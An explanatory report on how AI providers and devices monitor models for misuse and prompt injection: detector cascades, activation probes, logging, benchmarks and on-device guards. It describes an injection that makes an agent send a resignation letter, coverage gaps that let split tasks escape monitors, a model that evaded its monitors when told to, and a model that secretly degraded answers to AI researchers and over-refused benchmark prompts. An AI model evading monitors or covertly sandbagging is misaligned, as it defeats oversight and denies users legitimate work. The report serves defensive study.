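# On-device and provider-side safety monitoring of AI systems

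## What is monitored, and where can the check run?

Safety monitoring of an AI system means checking its inputs and outputs, by software or by people, for signs of harmful use or hijacking. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails, so they add separate programs that check inputs and outputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, describes such programs as now standard for frontier models, the most capable ones in use. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that technical safeguards of this kind do not reliably prevent harm in every setting.

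The check can run on a person's phone, on the servers of the company that runs the model, or somewhere in between. Its location largely determines what text it can examine, who else can read that text, and who can switch the check off.

### Two dangers with two different adversaries

Misuse means using an AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose, so the adversary is the user. For example, a man might ask a chatbot to write a text message that looks as if it came from his neighbour's bank, so that she will give up her password.

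Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads, to make the system act against its user. Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers* describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a user asks an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending mail) to write an out-of-office reply. The agent reads an email containing planted instructions and sends a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says its updated safeguards caught this attack. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing and blames a third party rather than the user or the AI. The underlying weakness is that developers join their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that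 current language models enforce no security boundary inside that prompt.

In a case of misuse, the laptop belongs to the adversary, who wants the check to fail, whereas in a case of injection it belongs to the victim, who would welcome the check. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) fits both dangers into one scheme, in which an agent interacts with a user, tools and outside parties, any of which may be hostile. The hostile message comes from the user in misuse and typically arrives in a tool's output in injection, but in both cases the harm happens only once the agent acts.

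### One request, from the phone to the model and back

For example, a person might type a question about a claim into an app that an insurer built on another company's model. The company that operates the model is the provider, and the insurer is its business customer.

On the phone, the question is ordinary text that the user, the app and the operating system can read. The app sends it to the insurer over an encrypted connection, and the insurer's servers decrypt it on arrival. (End-to-end encryption, by contrast, prevents a service that relays a message from reading it.) The servers usually add instructions for the model and perhaps the user's policy records. Insurer staff with the right access can read all of this.

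The request may next pass through a router the user has never heard of. Routers offer several providers' models at one address, and many businesses and programmers use them to reach providers. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how the router ends the sender's encrypted session and opens a new one to the provider, which leaves the whole exchange, including any passwords, in plain text inside the router. Even an honest router can therefore read the traffic, and the sender cannot tell whether the answer that comes back is the provider's or a substitute. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 such routers by Liu and colleagues, who found 9 that inserted malicious commands and 18 that abused login credentials passing through.

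A contractor can handle decryption at the edge of the provider's network. OpenAI, for example, uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its American and European regional addresses. The model itself also needs decrypted text, because it cannot work on encrypted input. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a description of the company's own AI servers, says this is why cloud AI cannot use end-to-end encryption in the usual sense. It also lists other ways user data can leak in an ordinary data centre. A machine that distributes traffic may log thousands of requests while engineers troubleshoot, and an administrator making an emergency backup may copy user data by accident. Apple is promoting a rival design, but these examples hold regardless.

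How much data the provider keeps after answering a request depends on the contract. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results from its detectors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also retains consumers' prompts and responses. Some business customers obtain zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that its personnel cannot review such content. If a detector flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, however, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. ZDR governs storage, so the provider's machines still process readable text while they produce the answer.

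The answer travels back through the same stops and can be read at each one. An agent repeats this round trip many times because it carries out the model's commands and includes the results in its next request. These results can bring in web pages, emails and files, along with any instructions planted in them.

### Five arrangements

Five arrangements for the check follow from this path. Real products often combine several.

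1. On the device. A detector runs on the user's own phone or computer. Apple has one called Communication Safety, which looks for nudity, gore and violence in photos and videos on a child's device. Client-side scanning, which checks messages before encryption and often reports to someone else, belongs here too.
2. In the customer's own systems. The business that builds on the model checks its users' traffic, or stores logs that the provider's software may scan. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, so for them some such checking is part of the bargain. The line is blurry in practice, because a business can send text to OpenAI's free moderation service for scoring and then apply its own rules to the result.
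3. At the provider, in readable form. Detectors run on the provider's servers, and the provider's staff may be able to read what the detectors flag. OpenAI's default logs are of this type.
4. At the provider, in sealed hardware. The check runs inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. Apple opened its sealed servers to AI requests in 2024, on its own chips, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces their extension to Google's data centres with NVIDIA chips. Apple built them to run models privately, but a detector could run in the same kind of enclosure.
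5. None. Nobody checks. Anyone can run and alter an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, with no detector attached. The language models that come built into phones are a milder case. According to *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), they run on hundreds of millions of devices, typically with no moderation on a server and no human in the loop. The vendor of the model that the paper audits does supply a guardrail, so "none" can be a matter of degree.

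### What a detector produces

A detector is a program, usually a trained classifier or a language model, that labels text, images or actions as suspect or not. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the manual for the company's free detector, describes the output as an overall yes or no, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm. In the manual's example, a single frame from a war film, the detector scores violence at 0.86 and flags it. Graphic violence scores 0.38 and is not flagged, and every other category scores below 0.003. The violence label is correct, but a war film isn't misuse. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. The detector can also flag a model's refusal if the refusal discusses the harmful subject.

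The detector flags every item whose score *s* is at or above a threshold *θ*. Two rates describe how well it performs.

- The detection rate is the share of harmful items that it flags, or P(*s* ≥ *θ* | harmful).
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, or P(*s* ≥ *θ* | harmless).

Lowering the threshold *θ* can only raise the detection rate and the false-positive rate. A detection rate means little on its own, since a detector that flags everything catches 100 percent of true cases. Pramod and colleagues report the detection rate with the false-positive rate held under 10 percent.

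A false-positive rate of 10 percent is fine for comparing detectors in a laboratory but far too high for live traffic, because misuse is rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a detector with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent catches 90 of them but also flags about 1,000 harmless requests, so eleven flags in twelve are wrong. At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, it would flag about 100,000 harmless requests to catch the same 90. Companies aim much lower. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's detector for weapons-related requests flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for its predecessor. Those shares include correct flags, but because misuse is so rare, they are a reasonable upper bound on the false-positive rate.

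The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. In one version of the Anthropic system, a lightweight detector screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a detector that used more compute. Refusing a tenth of all requests would be absurd, but checking them a second time is feasible, and it lets the first detector flag requests on weaker evidence.

A single figure per detector can also mislead because accuracy varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results on a scale where 1 means finding every harmful item with no false alarms. The detector scored 0.95 for sexual content but only 0.64 for threatening harassment and 0.67 for instructions on self-harm. These tests date from September 2024, and OpenAI warns developers who set their own thresholds that they may need to adjust them whenever it upgrades the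 underlying model.

### What can follow a flag

A flag has an effect only when the surrounding system responds to it by warning, blocking, recording or reporting. People who argue about monitoring often have different responses in mind.

Apple's Sensitive Content Warning only warns the user. According to Apple, the phone blurs an image that may contain nudity or violence before the user views it. Communication Safety can also block an image. If a passcode is set, a child under 13 cannot open the picture until a parent enters the code. Apple does not receive the images or any notice that the detector found something. Recording means keeping the flag, often with the text that caused it, as OpenAI does in its default logs. Reporting means notifying someone else, who may be the provider, a parent, the authorities or the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our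 customers* describes a scheme in which flags go to the business customer's own staff and Anthropic employees do not need to review them.

A false-positive rate that is tolerable for warnings may be far too high for reports, because a user can dismiss a mistaken warning with a tap, while a mistaken report can bring a stranger into someone's private affairs.

Timing also limits where the check can run. When an app displays an answer word by word, OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the full answer is available, too late to block what the user has already read. The problem is worse with agents, because nobody can retrieve data that an agent has already sent to an attacker.

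### Four standards for comparing the arrangements

How private a check is depends on who besides the user might read the content or learn of a flag, and on what stops them. The barrier may be a contract or a machine built without a way in. The difference matters because, as Apple points out, outside researchers generally cannot verify a cloud company's promise that it does not log certain data. In a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, argues that more privacy need not mean less safety. He says encryption and verifiable hardware can support strong safeguards without routine human access, though appeals and software updates remain hard to handle.

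Coverage is the share of actual use that the check reaches. Testing it means tracing every route a harmful request or planted instruction could take and checking whether a detector gets a readable copy before the harm is done. Gaps can be mundane. For example, OpenAI's moderation service examines what an agent sends to its tools and what the tools return, but not the tools' names and descriptions, and it does not classify audio.

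Tamper resistance depends on whether an adversary who owns the machine running the detector could turn it off, alter it or route traffic around it, and whether anyone would notice. Misuse and injection need separate assessments because the user is the adversary in misuse but the target in injection. The assessments also need to cover every intermediary between the user and the provider, since a dishonest router can change an answer after the provider has checked it.

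The last standard is whether the monitoring arrangement can detect patterns across users. Someone could split one harmful job into ten innocent-looking requests and send them from three accounts over two weeks. Connecting them requires a record of earlier requests and a way to tell that the three accounts belong to one actor. OpenAI and Anthropic both maintain that some of the most serious misuse can be detected only this way, and Anthropic gave this as the reason for keeping business customers' data for 30 days, starting with its model Fable 5.

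## How do providers detect misuse on their own servers?

Google's paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* points out that checking every exchange with a language model as capable as the one that produced it could double a provider's costs. Providers therefore screen traffic with a cheaper method and use the expensive check only on the small share that looks suspicious. If the second check confirms the suspicion, the provider blocks the answer or hands the request to a weaker model. Software, and sometimes employees, may review stored logs later, and the provider can restrict or close the user's account.

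### A cheap check on everything, a costly one on little

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's most capable models, describes two tiers of monitoring. The first is a fast classifier that identifies only whether a conversation touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. Most conversations don't, and they are not checked further. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, checks those that do. It determines which category of threat, if any, the response belongs to, and blocks the response if that category is high-risk. A student revising for a virology exam may well trigger the classifier, which cannot block an answer itself.

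Anthropic's first stage screens for harmful exchanges rather than for a topic. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the first stage sent about 5.5 percent of it to the second stage. The system combines the two detectors' scores for those exchanges, weighting the first 0.55 and the second 0.45, and compares the result with the threshold.

The second detector reads the answer together with the question, because some harmful answers seem harmless on their own. Anthropic's earlier design used separate detectors for questions and answers. Reading them together initially made the check use 50 percent more computing power, but the lightweight first stage more than offset that increase, so the final system needs about 3.5 percent of the computing power of the earlier design.

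Refusals fell by less than they appear to when the final design is compared with the 0.38 percent usually quoted for its predecessor, a figure from an earlier paper. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs themselves, the old one refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, an intermediate version 0.036 percent and the final one 0.05 percent. Most of the improvement was in cost and resistance to attack.

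### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, or 100 a day. The first detector catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. The second checks only the requests the first flagged. Of those, it catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
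|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 95 | about 10,000 | under 1% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 100 | about 46% |

Each check multiplies the odds that a flagged request is harmful by its detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. The first multiplies them by 0.95/0.001 = 950 and the second by 0.90/0.01 = 90, so odds of 1 to 100,000 become about 0.86 to 1. A small team could read the 186 requests a day that both checks flag, but would find it much harder to read the 10,000 flagged by the first check alone to find 95 harmful ones.

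All this assumes that the two detectors make independent errors, so that a harmless request that fooled the first is no likelier than any other to fool the second. In practice a toxicologist's question may look alarming to both. If the second detector wrongly flags 10 percent of the first one's false alarms instead of 1 percent, about 1,000 harmless requests remain and only 8 percent of the flags are correct. (Correlation among the harmful requests helps, since whatever the first detector caught is then easier for the second to catch too.)

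A provider therefore gains more from combining two different kinds of detector than from combining two of the same kind. On attacks collected from testers, Cunningham and colleagues found that two ordinary classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than with those of a detector that reads the model's internal state. Combining the two kinds worked best. Their errors were only partly independent, though, so the 46 percent in the table is optimistic for detectors with those rates.

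### Signals that exist only where the model runs

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. A router or business customer that handles only the text cannot use a probe, because the activations stay on the machine that runs the model.

The simplest probe computes *p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *x* is the list of activations at one token, *w* and *b* are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The provider's model already computes *x* as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model used as the detector.

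Training a probe is harder than the formula suggests because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe must score every token, and a single spurious spike could block a harmless answer. During training, Anthropic averages the scores over 16 tokens and puts most of the weight on the passages where the probe is most confident of harm. This weighting avoids teaching the probe that the opening of a harmful exchange is harmful, since it often isn't. On about 7,000 exchanges from testers seeking help with weapons, the best probe missed about 1.4 percent of attacks. That was nearly as good as a detector built from a whole language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

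Google built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble requests for ordinary security work. Its researchers compared the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job.

| Error in Google's tests | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
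| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack prompts that another model had disguised, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When Google used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8 percent to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars are wide. With another setting, the combination still beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since put such probes into Gemini. On the traffic in the example above, an error rate of 0.7 percent would mean 70,000 false alarms a day, so a probe like this makes sense as a first check but not for final decisions.

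Academic results can look better than this. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 percent on three datasets for probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Each check took under a millisecond. The 99 percent score covers only plainly worded prompts, because the researchers left out that dataset's disguised ones, and they did not test the probes against an adversary who adapts. F1 also depends on how common harm is in the data, so none of these scores would carry over to traffic in which 1 request in 100,000 is harmful.

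Probes can also flag problems while a model is still generating an answer. When OpenAI's activation classifiers indicate that a model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs, then blocks or resumes it. OpenAI uses this for higher-risk cases. It has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

The other internal signal is the model's reasoning, which many models write out before they answer and users often don't see in full. For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor that reads this reasoning alongside the agent's actions. It looks mainly for agents that exceed their users' instructions, for example by deleting files without being asked, rather than for users with bad intentions. The monitor runs while the agent works and can pause it, but the agent may do damage first. Reasoning is also becoming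 less informative. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down incriminating information, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

### Blocking, or a weaker model

When a developer's request triggers one of Anthropic's classifiers, the developer receives a normal response marked as a refusal, with the policy area named. Resending the request to a different Claude model will usually produce an answer. Anthropic's own apps can switch to a less capable model automatically, and users can turn this off. Switching reduces the potential damage while still giving wrongly flagged users an answer, though a somewhat worse one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that some requests are blocked outright and that the company considers an account's trustworthiness when it adjusts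 its safeguards.

Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does so only for biology, distillation (training one model on another's answers) and the development of frontier language models, the categories where its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026.

Anthropic also tried intervening without telling users. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model deliberately weakened its answers to requests it identified as cutting-edge AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and that researchers were angry within hours. According to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, with flagged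 requests falling back to Opus 4.8. Secrecy can help because an attacker who sees a refusal knows the attempt failed, but users who don't know their request was wrongly flagged can't contest it and may rely on a bad answer.

Visible false positives also cause problems. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent organisations testing Fable 5's abilities found that it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's checks may stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

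The same request can be misuse from one person and legitimate work from another, and the text often doesn't show which it is. OpenAI addresses this by vetting people and giving approved defenders more access. In OpenAI's own evaluation of defensive security work, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit when the default safeguards were on, and 92 percent with the access that approved defenders get.

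### Logs, reviewers and account action

Logs let the provider look for misuse that the live checks missed. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for most features of its developer service, but not for audio transcription or the free moderation tool. The company can keep logs longer when it needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may include the detectors' results, which show an investigator how the system classified a request at the time.

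Google's data retention periods vary by product. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the policy for developers who use the Gemini models directly, says that prompts, added context and answers are kept for 55 days. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, for business customers, allows up to 90 days for some models. For other companies' models that it classes as "Advanced AI", Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days. Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for at least 30 days, and automated systems assess it by default.

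Human reviewers see only a small part of the traffic, after automated systems have screened it. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, a manual one. At Google, authorised staff may review a project that consistently shows suspicious activity, and confirm or correct the detectors' classification. Human review comes late because of the base-rate arithmetic, since reviewers are useful only once software has cut the false alarms to a number they can read.

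Providers take graduated action against accounts. OpenAI may add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for vetted access, withdraw the riskiest capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. For accounts it considers high-risk, it also makes the model refuse more and lets its monitors examine more context, so past flags affect how the system handles later requests. Google Cloud may first ask the customer for an explanation. When a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*.

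Banning a business's account can cut off thousands of users. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without banning the whole account. Even so, it calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge can be used for both attack and defence.

### What the measurements show

Outsiders have tested commercial detectors more than providers' own detectors. In January and February 2025, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared specialised products with general language models asked to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes the test set, which contained 990 plainly worded prompts, split equally between benign, borderline and harmful, plus more than 5,000 disguised versions.

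The general models clearly outperformed the products. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded harmful questions in some of the most dangerous categories. Some products seemed to react to a prompt's disguise instead of its content, and would flag a hot chocolate recipe if it was written in the format of a known attack. No system had a detection rate above 80 percent in every category. The comparison was a little unfair to products built only to spot disguised prompts, and the models in it are now old. Still, it gave a good reason to use a separate check. In about 30 percent of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour contradicted its own judgement of the prompt, often because it answered a question that it would classify as harmful.

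Agents need a different test because the harm may build up over dozens of messages. Pramod and colleagues' misuse monitoring benchmark, published in October 2026, contains about 6,200 transcripts. In some, a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking steps. In others, a tool's output carries an injected instruction. The rest are harmless counterparts and conversations in which the agent refuses. The benchmark scores whether a monitor raises its first flag inside a "harm window", which runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the harmful goal.

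Pramod and colleagues tried 17 monitor configurations. These results are for three of them, which all used the open-weight model Gemma 4 as the monitor and allowed false alarms on at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split jobs caught | Split jobs caught in the window | Injections caught | Injections caught in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
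| Whole conversation, judging the intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% | over the false-alarm limit | over the false-alarm limit |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |

Monitors detect misuse better when they read the whole conversation and when they judge the agent's actions instead of people's requests. A monitor that judged the requests did no better than chance at separating injected transcripts from harmless ones.

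Most of the badly timed flags on split jobs came too early, often on preparatory steps. For a provider trying to stop misuse, an early flag is surely better than a late one, but it interrupts people before anything harmful has happened. Monitors also raised flags after the danger had passed. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the conversations on most models. A single Gemma model wrote all the completions, and the researchers caution that good results don't show how the monitors would perform against a determined adversary. Choosing thresholds on separate data would lower the in-window figures for split jobs by about 12 points on average.

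The best figures on determined adversaries come from Anthropic. Testers in a bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the final version of its weapons detector. They found one serious weakness, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design. No tester found a single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions, although experts outside the programme had done so against an intermediate version, with considerable effort. These figures cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic ran the tests itself.

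SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards switched on. The system refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3 percent of benign requests, down from 99 percent. OpenAI achieved the extra detection partly by accepting more false positives. The results include the model's own refusals as well as the detectors' effects, so they can't be used to measure the detectors' contribution alone.

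### What the provider's servers miss

A provider can check only what reaches its servers. It receives nothing from someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, and if a user splits a task among several providers, each receives only part of it. A user banned by one provider can also open an account with another.

Coverage also has gaps within a single company. OpenAI's two-tier system looks for biological, chemical and cyber threats, so other detectors have to catch a forged message from a bank. The monitor that reads Astra's reasoning does not cover one of OpenAI's older interfaces for developers. On another developer interface, the monitor still checks requests that carry no persistent identifier, but it cannot link them into one history or pause the conversation.

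Some customers' contracts exempt them from logging. OpenAI offers approved customers either zero data retention or a milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, and both keep nearly all content out of the abuse logs. Some Google Cloud customers can ask to opt out of logging, and for at least one model, customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review by default. Live detectors can still work on this traffic. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company's real-time classifiers apply even to customers with zero data retention. But if investigators learn afterward what an attack looked like, they have no earlier prompts from these customers to search. OpenAI therefore reserves the right to withdraw the exemption for particular models and customers, after written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm.

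## How well can a detector on the user's device work?

A detector on a phone can check material that no provider can read, such as a decrypted message or a call in progress. But a phone has far less memory and computing power than a server, and it runs on a battery. Developers therefore have to shrink the detector, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

### Making a detector small

The simplest option is a small model that only classifies. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a text detector around a model with 33 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model turns a prompt into a list of 384 numbers, and a simple classifier converts the list into a probability of harm, much as a probe does with activations. On a set of about 30,600 prompts, the detector caught 95.9 percent of the harmful ones and took 38 milliseconds per prompt. Llama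 Guard 2, a detector made from a full language model, took 255 milliseconds.

A classifier like this evaluates one piece of text at a time. Deciding whether an AI agent should press "Confirm" in a banking app is harder, because the detector has to interpret the screen and keep track of what the user asked for. That requires a bigger model, with perhaps one or two billion parameters. Developers have several ways to make a model of that size usable on a phone.

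Developers can make a detector small enough for a user's device through distillation, which here means training a small model on a large model's labels. They can also use quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Two billion parameters take 4 gigabytes at 16 bits each but 1 gigabyte at 4 bits. However, the rounding can damage the model. *SafeShield* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) cites studies in which compression introduced or worsened safety weaknesses in small models. Developers can also do without a separate detector and build the safety behaviour into the model that answers the user.

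### MobileGrail

In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) used distillation and quantisation to build a detector for agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. Before each action, the detector receives the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier screens. It then either allows the action or blocks it and gives the agent a reason, so that the agent can return to the user's task.

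The evidence that matters is often more than three screens old. In the paper's example, a user has authorised a money transfer, and the agent finds the recipient's number in WhatsApp at step 2. At step 6 it selects a different recipient, and at step 9 it confirms the payment. By then the screen with the right number is long gone. MobileGrail therefore keeps a short written record and updates it at every step. The record has three parts:

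- what the user authorised, including details the agent looked up on the user's behalf, such as the number
- actions that conflict with this, and any instructions that came from the screen instead of the user
- what the agent has already done, so that it does not make the same payment twice

Keeping on-screen instructions separate prevents planted text from being mistaken for the user's permission. In a related version of the detector, removing the first two parts made it intercept fewer violations (73.1 percent, down from 82.8) and block more harmless tasks (31.9 percent, up from 20.5).

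The detector also separates harm from the reasons to intervene. Selecting the wrong recipient for a payment, for example, is a reason to intervene, but it does no harm until the payment is confirmed. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier detectors, which used a single "unsafe" label for both, learned to flag harmless steps such as opening an app. MobileGrail labels only the harmful step "unsafe", but it may block at any point from the first action that the user's request doesn't explain.

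To train it, the researchers built 32 apps that recorded the effect of every action, so they could tell exactly which step caused a violation. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cloud model, judged about 21,600 steps and gave its reasoning, and Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, learned to imitate those responses. Reinforcement learning then refined the timing of its judgements, with the heaviest penalty for allowing the harmful step itself.

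The test set contains 210 recorded tasks that end in a violation. Each is paired with a harmless version in which the agent does the same thing with the user's permission.

| | Violations intercepted | Violations allowed | Blocked too early | Harmless tasks blocked | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B before training | 64.5% | 34.1% | 58.6% | 75.7% | not given |
| MobileGrail, fully trained | 76.2% | 20.3% | 5.2% | 15.7% | not given |
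| MobileGrail, 4-bit version timed on a phone | 71.4% | 19.0% | 6.6% | 14.3% | 4.7 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in the cloud | 95.5% | 3.4% | 13.4% | 7.6% | 5.1 s |

Training raised the share of violations the model intercepted from 64.5 to 76.2 percent, but its main effect was to reduce false alarms. Before training, the model also blocked three-quarters of the harmless tasks, which made it unusable. The trained model did about as well on apps it had never seen as on those from its training.

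The best accuracy and the 4.7-second delay come from different versions of the detector. The version timed on a phone had no reinforcement learning and wrote shorter reasoning. Quantisation itself lowered interception by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Even the fully trained version allowed one violation in five and interrupted nearly one harmless task in six. The cloud model allowed about one violation in thirty. Interruptions would probably be less frequent in daily use, because the harmless tasks were designed to resemble the attacks and involved things like payments and bookings.

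The delay matches the cloud model's, which includes the trip over the network. But it applies to every action, so a task with 20 steps would take about a minute and a half longer. The slowest tenth of checks took more than 7 seconds each on a test phone with a high-end chip, the Snapdragon 8 Elite. The detector's memory use peaked at 3.67 GiB, far above the 1 gigabyte that the parameters alone would need. A smaller base model reduced the peak to 1.1 GiB, but detectors built on it intercepted only 58 or 59 percent of violations.

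Zhang and colleagues also tested MobileGrail as a guard for a live agent on 110 tasks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 because a blocked agent could return to the user's task. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, since an attack stopped halfway counts as partial. The agent in this test was a model with 27 billion parameters, too large to run on an ordinary phone. If such an agent runs on a server, the server already receives the user's screens, so a local detector only avoids sending them to a second company.

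### Building safety into the main model

When the model that answers the user also runs on the phone, a separate detector has to share the phone's memory with it. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) at Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, tested this setup in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*. They paired a Llama model of 1 billion parameters with a guard model that reads each finished answer and replaces unsafe ones with a refusal. On a collection of harmful prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 71 to 99 percent, but the pair needed twice the memory and more than twice the computing power than the Llama model alone.

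Their alternative, published in June 2026, is a soft prompt, a set of about 100 learned vectors that the phone places in front of the user's prompt. The vectors are in the numerical form the model uses internally for words, but they do not correspond to readable text. The model's own parameters stay the same.

The researchers train the vectors to make the model imitate the pair. Let *p* be the distribution of responses from the model with its guard, and *q* the distribution from the model with the soft prompt. Where the guard considers an answer safe, training rewards *q* for giving the same answer, and where it does not, for giving a fixed refusal. The gap between them is the total variation distance, D(*p*, *q*), which is 0 if the two systems respond identically and 1 if their responses never overlap. For any score φ that rates a response *r* between −1 and 1,

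|E_*p*[φ(*r*)] − E_*q*[φ(*r*)]| ≤ 2 D(*p*, *q*).

If the distance is 0.05, for example, the two systems' average scores can differ by at most 0.1. The guarantee covers only how closely the detector matches the guard, and a perfect imitation would copy the guard's mistakes too. It also doesn't limit how large the distance could be on prompts unlike those in training.

The soft prompt improved the safety of two of the models by 20 percent on the harmful prompts, using under 1 percent more memory and under 10 percent more computing. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, the improvement was just over 5 percent. The models also became slightly less useful. On a phone, accuracy fell from 52.5 to 48.5 percent on school maths problems and from 68.9 to 65.4 percent on a test of following instructions.

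These safety scores come from Llama Guard 3-8B, a larger relative of the guard used in training, so the two may make the same mistakes. Unlike a separate detector, a soft prompt produces a refusal but no score, so there is no threshold to adjust and no flag to record. It still seems a sensible choice for a phone that has no room for a second model.

### Starting on the device and finishing in the cloud

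Smartwatches and smart glasses cannot continuously run even the small models described so far. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (April 2026), Cheng, Chen and colleagues proposed that a tiny model on the device write the first four to eight words of an answer and a cloud model finish the sentence. Their local model, with 28 million parameters, produced four words in 55 milliseconds on a small circuit board. A cloud model alone can take 0.2 to 5 seconds to begin answering.

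The design was meant for speed, but it also lets the device decide first whether to refuse. The researchers tried 80 prompts that a model should not answer directly. The local model explicitly refused 31. Of the other 49, the cloud model steered 33 to a harmless ending. When asked how to pirate music, for instance, the local model began "The best way to get individual tracks in" and the cloud model continued "nice quality is to purchase them legally". The remaining 16 prompts, a fifth of the total, were failures.

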